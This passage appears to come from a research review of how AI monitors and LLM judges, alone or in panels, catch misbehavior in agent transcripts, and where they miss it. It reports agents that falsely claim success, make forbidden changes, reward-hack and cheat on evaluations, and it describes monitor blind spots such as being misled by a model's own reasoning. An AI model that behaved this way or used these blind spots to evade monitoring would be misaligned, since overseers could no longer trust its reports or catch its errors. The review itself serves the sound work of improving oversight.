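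Chen's results suggest the opposite for larger pools. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A smooth statistical model of shared difficulty, fitted to the correlations between pairs of models, predicted 2.1%. Its predictions matched the observed rate for pairs but fell further below it as the pool grew, as would happen if no model could solve a few of the problems. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and with only 17 problems that every model failed, the size of the gap is uncertain.

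Shared failures also depend on the format of the task. Chen's models had none on 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when they had to write their own answers to 79 questions from the same test, all of them failed on 10. Guessing probably explains part of this, since with enough models, one is likely to pick the right option by luck. Luck will seldom help a triage panel, even though a judge's yes or no resembles a multiple-choice answer, because a judge that flags 1% of harmless transcripts would flag only about 1% of the bad ones that look harmless to it.

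Kim and colleagues simulated something similar to an any-objection panel. Twenty language models ranked job applicants, and each model's top quarter got an interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. The models' choices were therefore far from independent, but the 20% isn't a rate of shared errors, because many of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

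For a panel of two to five judges, it seems better to start by assuming that difficulty varies smoothly, since that fits Kohli's data well. Transcripts could easily be worse, because some misbehavior leaves no evidence in them, and adding judges can't help catch it.

### Models that estimate dependence

Statisticians have ways to model the overlap between judges instead of assuming it away. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model that physicists developed for magnets. It gives every judge a number *h* for how readily it flags, and every pair of judges a number *w* for how strongly they tend to flag together. With *v* = 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, the probability of a particular set of verdicts is proportional to

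exp(Σ *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σ *w*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. Bad and harmless items can have separate values of *h* and *w*. Two flags from judges that usually flag harmless items together then count for less than two flags from judges that seldom do.

An algorithm can fit these numbers without knowing which items are bad, by alternating between estimating the labels and updating the numbers. With six judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues reached 90% accuracy at deciding whether a passage answered a question, 79% on toxic comments and 68% on faulty summaries. A weighted majority vote that assumed the judges were independent reached 82%, 72% and 61%.

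Latent-factor models instead assume that each item has a hidden feature, such as difficulty or length, that affects all the judges, and that the judges err independently once this feature is fixed. Both possibilities in the table above are simple latent-factor models, with visibility or difficulty as the hidden feature. *From Many Voices to One* describes a more elaborate version that separates an item's true quality from features that mislead the judges. This version reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 25%.

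Kohli is more pessimistic about sophisticated ways of combining votes. The stable methods in that study closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, but these methods largely ignored dependence between judges. The one method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but made results worse on another. Kohli didn't test the Ising model, so the two sets of results don't really conflict.

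For an any-objection panel, these models could help a developer decide which flags to read first, by discounting agreement between judges that share false alarms. They could also estimate how many bad transcripts every judge missed, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the assumed form of the dependence between judges. For three judges with the recall and correlation in the table, an Ising model with only pairwise terms implies a panel recall of about 82%, even if a fifth of the bad transcripts are invisible to every judge and the true recall is 79%.

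Reweighting the judges cannot find bad transcripts that every judge passed. With yes-or-no verdicts, these transcripts have the same results as tens of thousands of harmless ones, so the model assigns all of them the same probability of being bad. Numeric scores would help a little, since a 3 out of 10 is more suspicious than a 0.

The low base rate in triage is another obstacle. About half of the items were positive in the toxicity and summary datasets, whereas only one transcript in a thousand is bad in the running example. An algorithm that looks for two groups without labels might well separate long transcripts from short ones instead of bad from harmless. Developers would probably need to give it some confirmed cases to prevent this.

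### Shared misses on agent transcripts

Very few published results cover shared misses on actual agent transcripts. One of the clearest comes from *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents. Rule-based checks found 27 safety violations in more than 2,000 runs. A Gemini 3 Flash judge that read the full conversations, including every tool call, missed 12 of them. On a second attempt, with the server's audit logs as well, it missed the same 12. If the two attempts had been independent, the second would have caught six or seven of those.

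Both attempts used the same model, so the result is better evidence about repeating a judge than about combining different ones. It does show that an "invisible" transcript can still contain evidence. The rule-based checks worked by matching details of tool calls that were also available to the judge, and the judge sometimes explained away the agent's behavior.

Different models can also be misled by the same cue, such as confident wording. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that announce success on a task they have failed. On simulated customer-service runs, judges including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B gave these false successes lower failure scores than runs in which the agent admitted failing. This happened in all 25 combinations of judge and prompting condition. A panel of these three models would probably miss many of the same false successes,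 but average scores don't show how many.

We still lack a count of how often several different judges all miss the same truly bad transcripts. Mohammadi's support-desk test comes close, but all three of its verdicts came from one model. Tests of judges usually report only each judge's recall, though the data for such a count must already exist for many of them. AutoMonitor-Bench, for example, ran all its models on the same samples, so its raw verdicts would show how often any set of those judges failed together.

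If enough judges read them, even 100 confirmed bad transcripts could show whether some are invisible to every judge or difficulty varies smoothly. Nine judges with 60% recall and a correlation of 0.375 would all miss about 20 of the 100 if a fifth were invisible, but only about 7 if difficulty varied smoothly. With three judges, the numbers would be about 21 and 18, too close to tell apart with only 100 transcripts. The bad transcripts would also have to be identified by something other than the judges, such as the rule-based checks in *Claw-Eval*, because otherwise the sample would leave out those that every judge misses.

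## What makes two judges miss different transcripts?

Judges that miss different transcripts disagree with each other. If two judges have recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂ and disagree on a share *d* of the bad transcripts,

panel recall = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *d*) / 2.

When both judges have the same recall, the second therefore adds half of *d*. Two independent judges with 60% recall disagree on 48% of the bad transcripts, so the second adds the 24 points calculated earlier.

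A developer can make judges disagree by sampling the same judge again, rewording its prompt, switching to another model, showing it a different part of the transcript, or adding a check that isn't a language model. Which of these works depends on why the first judge missed the transcript. Another sample may help if the miss came from random variation in the judge's output, but it won't if the evidence was in a tool result that the judge never received.

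### Two experiments with planted faults

Two experiments cover most of these options. Mohammadi's support-desk experiment uses a scripted agent that handles refund requests. It has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply to the customer is exactly what it would have been without the fault. For example, the agent may issue a refund without checking that the customer is eligible.

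| Judge | What it reads | Recall | False alarms in 100 correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model | Request and final reply | 61% | 33 |
| Same model, told to check each step | Everything | 86% | 0 |
| Majority of three samples of the step-checking judge | Everything | 84% | 1 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check each step | Everything | 99% | 100 |
| Eight fixed rules | Tool calls and results | 67% | 0 |

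For the other experiment, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct runs of a simulated hospital records system and made 416 copies with one error each, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped lab test. Another 60 copies had harmless edits. Six open-weight models from three families judged every run. With the full transcript, they caught between 71% and 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs.

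### Sampling the same judge again

Language models generate text with some randomness, so a judge can pass a transcript once and flag it the next time. But most judges usually give the same verdict again. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran a judge twice on each of 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations and got the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Ghafouri's judges repeated 93.4% of their verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% agreement across repeated runs of a single judge with a fairly high randomness setting, and 76% agreement between different judges.

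The table converts these figures into recall, assuming that the two verdicts agree as often on bad transcripts as they do overall and that both have the same recall.

| Two verdicts from | Agreement | Recall added by the second |
|---|---|---|
| One customer-service judge | 98.2% | 0.9 points |
| One clinical judge | 93.4% | 3.3 points |
| One judge with high randomness | 86% | 7 points |
| Two different judges | 76% | 12 points |
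| Two independent judges with 60% recall | 52% | 24 points |

These estimates are rough, because a judge's verdicts may well vary more between samples on bad transcripts than on ordinary ones. Still, they suggest that a second sample from the same judge usually adds much less than a different judge does.

A consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, yet its preferences depended more on the order of the answers than most other judges' did. Im's judge was worse on the cases that matter most. It passed all 11 conversations in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when it shouldn't have, for example by canceling a reservation against the airline's policy.

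Mohammadi's majority vote took 30.2 seconds per transcript, compared with 10.4 for a single pass, and caught slightly fewer faults. A majority vote is a poor test of the any-objection rule, but no rule could have gained much on five of the six fault types, because the single pass had already caught 248 of those 250 faults. Nearly all of the single pass's misses were invented promises in the final reply, and whether it caught one depended on the wording. It caught the promise of a voucher 8 times out of 8, but the other three promises only once in 42 runs. Most of these promises also got past all three samples.

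### Rewording the prompt

A new prompt can make a judge flag more readily without changing which transcripts look suspicious to it. Ghafouri tried three instructions: an overall assessment, a step-by-step check and a clinical safety checklist. Ghafouri measured how well the judges told faulty runs from correct ones by subtracting the share of matching correct runs they flagged from the share of faulty runs they flagged. With the same evidence, changing the instruction moved this difference by at most 10 percentage points. Two prompts with the same difference could still miss different runs, but Ghafouri doesn't report how much their misses overlapped.

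Giving the judge more guidance can work much like lowering its threshold. Im added the airline's or shop's policy document to the prompt of GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the document, Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes and failed 11 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct. With it, Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of those 55 conversations. Two weaker models hardly changed, and still passed 10 or 11 of the forbidden changes even with the document.

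Changing a judge's prompt is more likely to change what the judge misses if the new prompt asks about a different part of the transcript. Mohammadi gave the same model the full transcript and asked it either to check every step or to judge only the final reply. The model flagged none of 141 correct runs under either prompt.

| Fault | Runs | Caught when checking each step | Caught when judging the reply |
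|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged | 200 | 200 | 138 |
| Agent stopped too early | 50 | 44 | 47 |
| Invented promise | 50 | 9 | 13 |
| All | 300 | 253 | 260 − 62 = 198 |

In the last cell, judging the reply missed 62 of the faults that left the reply unchanged. It would otherwise have caught 260 faults. A panel of both versions would avoid that loss and catch between 260 and 272 of the 300 faults, depending on the overlap. The step check alone caught 253, so the panel would gain 2 to 6 percentage points, with no observed false alarms. However, 141 correct runs are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 2.6%, which would mean some 2,600 false alarms in the running example.

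Some misses happen even though the judge notices the evidence. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that a value the agent reported contradicted the patient's record. Telling the judge that any such contradiction counts as an error might fix these misses, but sampling it again with the same instruction probably wouldn't.

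### Switching to another model

Adding a different model helps most when the first one has a weakness the second doesn't share. In the clinical experiment, MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges missed none, so adding any one of them would have caught those four.

But all six models often missed misreported values, such as a lab result that differs from the one in the record. On average they caught 49% of these, and a majority vote caught only 35%. Combining all six judges widened the gap between faulty and correct runs to about 85 points, from 81 for the best single judge. This fits the earlier finding that models from different families share many errors, though fewer than models from the same family.

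An any-objection rule over the six judges would have had a recall of at least 96%, the recall of the best single judge. Its false positive rate would have been between 14%, the highest rate of any single judge, and 39%, the sum of all six rates. In the running example, that is 14,000 to 39,000 false alarms.

Two judges can make the same errors even when they are very different kinds of model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three language-model judges on 5,003 human-labeled judgments, including judgments of essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Jev is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a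 second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models repeated the errors too.

Some of that overlap may come from the labels. On graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters, which could happen if the raters followed unwritten conventions. The figures also cover only the classifiers' most confident errors, so the overlap on closer calls may be smaller. Even so, both kinds of judge read the same text, and changing how they processed it did surprisingly little to reduce the overlap.

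Choosing a judge from a different developer than the agent might also help, in case judges are more lenient toward models from their own developer, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient toward failures by a Claude agent, and GPT-6 Sol toward failures by GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini was harder on GPT-4o even though OpenAI makes both. Ghafouri saw signs of favoritism that disappeared after accounting for the type of fault. Models can still disagree often, since the four judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* split two against two on 27% of conversations. Those splits include harmless conversations, so they don't directly measure recall.

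### Changing what the judge reads

A judge can't tell a faulty run from a correct one if the fault leaves no trace in what the judge reads. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of each type of fault that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, so those catches were luck. When the same model could read every step and had to check each one, it caught all 200 faults.

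Putting the two judges in a panel would raise recall from 86% to 92–95%. But the reply-only judge also flags 33% of correct runs, or about 33,000 harmless transcripts in the running example, and it would have flagged many of its extra catches anyway.

The gaps below show how much each kind of evidence adds for Ghafouri's six judges. Each gap is again the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of matching correct runs flagged, averaged over the judges when given the step-by-step instruction.

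| What the judges read | Gap, final answer unchanged | Gap, final answer changed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 point | 0 points | 54% |
| Tool calls as well | 46 points | 16 points | 39% |
| Tool calls and hospital records returned | 81 points | 68 points | 7% |
| All of this and the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 59 points | 6% |

Giving the judges the hospital records made them better at spotting errors and also cut false alarms from 39% to 7%, whereas lowering the threshold can't do both. So a developer whose judge isn't yet given tool results should probably provide them before paying for a second judge.

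Giving the judge the agent's reasoning barely changed false alarms but lowered the gap on misreported values by 18 points. A judge that reads the reasoning might therefore pair well with one that doesn't. Ghafouri's study doesn't report how many errors such a pair would catch, but its data could show this.

A judge with a narrower view also caught more natural faults in a small test. Mohammadi let a language model handle 60 refund requests, and the fixed rules flagged 13 of the runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge caught 11 of these, and the step-checking judge caught 6. The reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the rules can't detect every type of fault.

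### Anthropic's monitors on three real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a real example of judges with different blind spots. In addition to the offline monitor described earlier, which reads finished transcripts, the company ran two other kinds of monitor on three of its four incidents. One was the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before the agent takes it. The other was the set of cyber classifiers that normally stop customers from using Claude for attacks.

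The table gives the share of actions that each monitor flagged, or the share of turns for the cyber classifiers.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with the model's reasoning | About 1%, missed | Caught | About 50%, caught |
| Offline, without the reasoning | About 50% | Probably missed | No figure |
| Auto mode | 66%, caught | 7%, mostly missed | 55%, caught |
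| Cyber classifiers | Over 40%, caught | Over 40%, caught | Over 40%, caught |

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's stated reasoning misled the offline monitor. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and tool results, it flagged about half of the actions. But Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident with the internal research model if that model hadn't noticed the harm it was causing and said so in its reasoning.

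Auto mode and the offline monitor with reasoning each caught two of the three incidents, but they missed different ones. Flagging every transcript that either one objected to would have caught all three, and so would running the offline monitor both with and without the reasoning and combining the results the same way. With only three incidents, this could easily be luck, and all three came from tests built by the same outside partner.

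The false alarms are a bigger problem. Anthropic uses neither auto mode nor the cyber classifiers in cybersecurity tests, because both flag too much there. The instructions alone triggered the cyber classifiers within the first 7,000 tokens, and the classifiers flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet. A panel that included these classifiers would be useless for triage, because it would catch every incident by flagging practically every cybersecurity test.

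Running the offline monitor both with and without the reasoning looks more practical. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the version without reasoning, but in the clinical experiment, leaving it out raised false alarms only from 6% to 7%.

### Adding a check that isn't a language model

A rule-based program can catch errors that language models tend to overlook or treat as acceptable, because it compares values directly and applies the same test every time. Ghafouri's program, for example, checked the patient's identity, the dose and whether the agent had looked up a required lab result. But a rule-based program misses any error its author didn't write a rule for.

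| Planted error | Runs | Rule-based checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient or dose | 78 | 100% | 100% |
| Skipped lab check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| False claim of completion | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Ignored lab result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Swapped unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

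Flagging a run when either the checker or the majority objected caught 97% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, this would have caught about 96%, so their misses overlapped no more than chance would predict. Every error they both missed was a misreported value, the only type of error for which neither caught every case.

The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the errors. It missed only the 38 skipped lab checks, and the checker caught all of those. Together they caught every error, so the judges' majority vote added nothing. But the grader requires reference answers, which a developer sorting real transcripts won't have, so the 97% figure is more relevant.

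These results provide little information about the checker's false alarms. Ghafouri kept only correct runs that both the grader and the checker had accepted, so neither could raise a false alarm on them. The checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 unedited runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the lab result that justified this, so they were arguably real errors. The study gives no false positive rate for the majority vote, but the six judges' individual rates add up to 39%, so at most 13% of the correct runs can have had flags from three or more judges.

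Im's even simpler rule compared whether a request should have changed the database with whether the database changed. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only 2 of the 55 fully correct conversations. But it doesn't check whether an expected change was the right one, and it caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators found something wrong with the agent's decision to change or not change the data.

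GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy document, caught 34 of those 53. Adding the rule would have raised this to at least 40, because the rule found six forbidden changes that Sol had passed. Recall would rise from 64% to at least 75%, and false alarms from 11 of 55 to at most 13. However, applying the rule requires knowing whether each request should lead to a change. Im took this from the benchmark's answer key, but a developer would have to specify it for each type of request.

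A rule adds little to a judge if it doesn't check the part of the transcript where the judge makes mistakes. Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed 43 faults, 41 of which were invented promises. The eight fixed rules don't check the text of the reply, so they would have caught only two of the faults the judge missed.

Stricter rules can also fail outside the test they were written for. Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that required the agent to call its tools in the standard order. It caught all 50 faults in which the agent used the wrong tool, with no false alarms on the 100 scripted runs. When a language model handled the requests, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight rules had passed, mostly because the agent escalated a case more than once or without checking eligibility.

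## What does a behavior-specific judge add to a general one?

A behavior-specific judge can flag cases that a general judge would consider acceptable, because its prompt or training defines one behavior, often with examples. It is unlikely to flag anything outside that definition, which is a milder form of the limit on fixed rules, which catch only the errors their authors had in mind. A general judge can flag misbehavior that nobody anticipated, but it has to determine what counts as misbehavior while checking for every kind at once, and it may label a serious act as a minor problem. One training monitor, for example, recorded a reward hack as inefficient tool use.

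A behavior-specific judge can use a definition that rules out excuses in advance. *Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs' guide to a tool for testing models for single behaviors, gives the example of self-preferential bias, in which a model that should choose neutrally favors itself. The judge must count any such choice as bias, "regardless of its justification". A general judge might accept a plausible reason for the choice, much as Ghafouri's clinical judges sometimes noticed a contradiction in the records and still called the run safe.

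### Training a judge on one behavior

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what a judge gains and loses by specializing in one behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on different kinds of misbehavior and tested each version on AutoMonitor-Bench. Before training, the model missed 59% of the safety violations in code. After training on that behavior alone, it missed none and wrongly flagged only 3% of the benign samples, but it missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks.

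More varied training data didn't solve the problem. The untrained model missed 49% of the specification gaming, and a version trained on the full set of 153,581 samples missed 70%, because gaming was still unfamiliar to it. Training on sycophancy in question answering reduced misses for almost every behavior, but only because that version flagged most transcripts, with false positive rates of 64% to 93%.

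A developer should therefore use a specialist alongside a general judge rather than in place of one. Under the any-objection rule, the untrained model and the code-safety version would together catch every safety violation in that test set, and at least as much specification gaming as the untrained model catches alone.

The perfect score on code safety probably won't hold elsewhere. Yang and colleagues built the training and test sets the same way, and the coding samples came from existing synthetic data. The specialist may have learned what insecure code looks like in that data, which is easier than recognizing it in real transcripts.

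### An ordering agent and its three-part rubric

*Catching One in Five*, published in June 2026, examines a judge whose headings left out half of the problems that human review found. Lumivate, which runs agents that take food and drink orders by chat, tested its agent for a coffee brand in Singapore on generated conversations in English and Mandarin, with five to nine customer turns each. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and must get explicit confirmation before it places an order.

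A language model judged whether the agent in each conversation understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its replies. It gave a pass or fail on each of the three and could add a note about a suspected bug. Separately, an automatic gate passed or failed the whole conversation.

An analyst read the full conversations and tool calls to find out what had actually gone wrong, and recorded a pattern only if it recurred across conversations, types of request or languages. In the largest batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second checker tried to refute each one. The checker confirmed 85 and explicitly refuted 22.

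In one batch, the automatic system caught 2 of the 9 recurring patterns that the analyst confirmed, which is where the "one in five" in the title comes from. With so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 6% to 55%. The gate caught none of the 23 confirmed defects in a batch of 100 conversations.

These figures provide very little evidence about the judge, however, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded check. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a bug note on 125, and the gate failed none of them.

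The notes also show that Lumivate's judge filed many problems under brand voice when its rubric had no category for them. A keyword search found that 114 of the 125 notes described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge had filed 113 of these under brand voice. It did the same with a test scenario in which a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway.

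| Type of problem | Confirmed patterns | Heading in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the cart and order | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and tool use | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Guardrails, such as order confirmation | 3 | None |
| Recovery, such as after an escalation | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

The abstract says that most confirmed defects fell in areas without a heading, but by this count it was exactly half, 15 of 30.

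A wrong heading matters less in triage than it did here if every flag sends the transcript to a reader. A reader who opened a conversation flagged for "brand voice" would still find the allergy. A wrong heading does harm when a team reads only the flags that sound serious, or sets a higher threshold for those that sound mild.

*Catching One in Five* concludes that the judge mostly saw the defects and had nowhere to put them, but its data don't support so strong a claim. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations, while two annotators who independently read a sample of 80 together found defects in 16, or 20%. If that sample was typical and the annotators missed little, at most about a third of the notes can have been right. The study also doesn't match the notes to the confirmed defects, so the judge's recall is unknown.

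It proposes adding headings for the four missing areas and failing any conversation that scores low on any of them. This change is expected to fix the labels but find few additional problems that span several turns, because the judge would still need to compare the cart or the open order between turns. Lumivate has left that experiment for later.

### Named categories plus "other"

A single prompt can list known behaviors and leave room for unknown ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) built a reviewer with such a prompt to look for cheating in its evaluations of AI models. For each benchmark, the prompt lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what to include and exclude, and adds an "other" category. The reviewer also receives the run's original score and information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a software bug.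 That should make it easier to tell a legitimate solution from a shortcut.

Three different models review each transcript and give a confidence from 1 to 10 for every category they apply. CAISI then reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. It doesn't explain how it counts a model that reports nothing, which could greatly affect recall. When one model gives a confidence of 10 and the other two report nothing, the average is 3.3 if the missing scores count as zero, so the transcript isn't reported. If the missing scores are left out, the average is 10 and one model's report is enough.

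Averaging could hurt detection of unfamiliar cheating most, because reviewers are more likely to disagree about which category it belongs in. Suppose all three reviewers are 8 out of 10 sure that a model cheated, but one picks "other" and the other two pick different named categories. If scores are averaged within each category and a missing score counts as zero, each category scores only 2.7. A developer could avoid this by taking each reviewer's highest score in any category before combining them. CAISI reports neither recall nor a false positive rate, so the effect of its choices on either is unknown.

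### Petri and Bloom

Petri gives one judge many more headings. Anthropic released this open-source testing tool in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026, alongside the release of version 3.

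In a Petri test, one model plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge then reads the conversation. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge has 38 built-in dimensions and scores each from 1 to 10, with a written justification. Some dimensions are narrow, such as unprompted flattery of the user, while others are broad, such as "concerning", which covers anything concretely concerning or dangerous. The judge scores both kinds in one pass, and the broad ones can pick up behavior that the narrow ones leave out.

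A developer who uses these scores for triage needs a separate threshold for each dimension, set on transcripts known to be harmless. Some dimensions measure good behavior or the realism of the test, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* warns that judges are "not perfectly calibrated across dimensions", so a score of 6 might be rare on one dimension and common on another.

Bloom, which Anthropic researchers released in December 2025, tests for one behavior at a time. A researcher describes the behavior, and the tool generates scenarios, runs them and has a judge score how strongly the behavior appears, again from 1 to 10. The current version, Petri Bloom, runs on Petri's framework and comes with more than 20 ready-made descriptions. Meridian Labs advises users to describe what someone would see in a transcript, under what conditions the behavior counts and how it might come about. Besides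 the behavior, the judge scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the model realized it was being tested.

To check the original tool's judge, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team had refined the judge's prompt by looking at those two models' mistakes, so the comparison probably favors both models.

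They also used hidden instructions to give models ten unusual habits, such as promoting themselves, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered. Bloom's scores clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model did about as often. Giving Bloom examples of the habits made no noticeable difference, so a written description was apparently enough.

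Neither check measures recall. A judge can rank transcripts in the same order as people do and still score most of the bad ones below 7, the threshold that Gupta and colleagues use. A judge with low recall can also clearly separate the altered model from the unaltered one. For example, if a habit appeared in all 50 of the altered model's conversations, a judge could do this by flagging only 15 of them and none of the unaltered model's, which would miss 70% of the conversations with the habit.

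Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behavior and then Bloom to measure how common it is. The same order makes sense for triage. When a general judge finds a new kind of misbehavior, the developer can write a definition from the confirmed case and run a behavior-specific judge over the old transcripts, which could find earlier cases the general judge missed.

### Small specialist judges

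Running a separate judge for every behavior would take little compute if small models were good enough. In 2026, one researcher tested this by training the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 2B on about 1,800 samples of secure and insecure code. The judge then had to distinguish the answers of two larger models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave more widely.

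On everyday safety questions, such as whether deli meat is safe during pregnancy, the specialist gave the first model's answers higher misalignment scores than the second's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them about the same. The specialist's advantage was small but surprising, since it had been trained only on code. On coding questions, it picked the less secure of two answers about 66% of the time, compared with 64% for Sonnet. But it missed a vulnerability that Sonnet caught, involving a command that wasn't in the specialist's training examples.

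An earlier specialist seemed to work very well until the researcher compared misaligned models with harmlessly fine-tuned ones and found that it had learned to recognize fine-tuning in general. A specialist trained on real incidents could fail in a similar way, for example by learning to recognize the project in which all the incidents happened.

The second test used AuditBench, a collection of Llama 3.3 70B models in which Anthropic researchers had implanted 14 hidden quirks. The researcher trained the specialist further on 413 responses related to four of the quirks, using Sonnet 4.5's scores as labels. Given one new transcript that showed a quirk and one that didn't, the specialist scored the first higher about 77% of the time.

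Triage needs a very low false positive rate. If the scores for good and bad transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, a judge with this accuracy would catch only about 10% of the bad transcripts at a 1% false positive rate, and about 6% at 0.5%.

The researcher then offered the specialist as a tool to an agent, run by Sonnet, that had to work out each model's quirk. A small first trial gave mixed results. In a second, with a prompt that required the agent to use the specialist, the agent's success rate was 60%, compared with 48% without the tool, but the gain disappeared with 25 runs per quirk. Results varied by quirk:

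- The specialist significantly helped with one quirk from its training data, called reward wireheading, which the agent had struggled to identify alone.
- It significantly hurt with another, secret loyalty, which the agent had already been identifying well. The tool seems to have drawn the agent away from the right answer.
- On two quirks outside its training data, the success rate changed by +4 and −16 percentage points, and neither change was distinguishable from chance.

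The experiment's roughly 700 investigations cost about $520 in total. The specialist accounted for at most 0.02% of the running costs and the Sonnet agent for at least 97%. Using the specialist didn't shorten the investigations, and costs rose by 17% when the prompt required the agent to use it. In triage, the judge reads the transcripts itself and doesn't need an agent to consult it, so a small specialist would be cheap to run, but people would still have to read its false alarms.

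### One long rubric or several short ones

A developer with ten definitions of misbehavior can put them all in one prompt or give each its own. A single prompt needs only one pass over each transcript, while separate prompts let the judge handle one question at a time. Several experiments are relevant to this choice, but none compares the two designs' recall of misbehavior.

Rao and Callison-Burch come closest to testing this comparison. They ran their language-model judges once with the whole rubric and once with a separate request for each criterion. Accuracy changed somewhat, but their main conclusions did not. Separate requests also raised the cost by far less than the number of criteria would suggest. However, their judges weren't reading agent transcripts, where the fault may be somewhere among hundreds of tool calls.

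One reason to separate the questions is the halo effect, where a good overall impression raises the scores on every trait. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 language models that graded essays. After accounting for other differences, the remaining correlation between trait scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In a direct comparison on two sets of essays, no model had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human raters. If the same thing happens in triage, a transcript that looks professional could get low scores under all ten headings. It is unclear whether separate prompts would prevent that, because the same model would form a similar impression each time.

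Separate scores are useful even within one prompt, because an overall score can hide a weak category. In *Autorubric* (2026), a judge had 70% recall for brevity and only 14% for verbosity. A developer who saw a similar gap between two kinds of misbehavior would know which one most needed its own judge.

The length of the definitions may also matter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs on a set of questions and answers, and found that more detailed prompts made judges stricter but changed accuracy little. Every design's accuracy was between 92.7% and 98.3%. As with the policy document in Im's experiment, a specific judge with a long definition might therefore catch more cases only because it flags more transcripts. A fair comparison would use the same model and transcripts for both designs and set their thresholds to give the same overall false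 positive rate.

### False positives from ten behaviors

Each additional judge adds its own false alarms. Suppose the developer in the running example writes one judge for each of ten behaviors, and each judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless transcripts. If no two judges flag the same harmless transcript, together they flag 5%. If their errors are independent, they flag 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%.

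| Behaviors | Harmless transcripts flagged, if independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 2,473 | 2,498 |
| 10 | 4,884 | 4,995 |
| 20 | 9,529 | 9,990 |
| 38 | 17,326 | 18,981 |

The last row has as many behaviors as Petri has dimensions. The true numbers would probably be lower, especially if every prompt goes to the same model, because several judges would flag the same odd-looking transcripts. In the extreme case, all ten judges would flag the same 500 transcripts.

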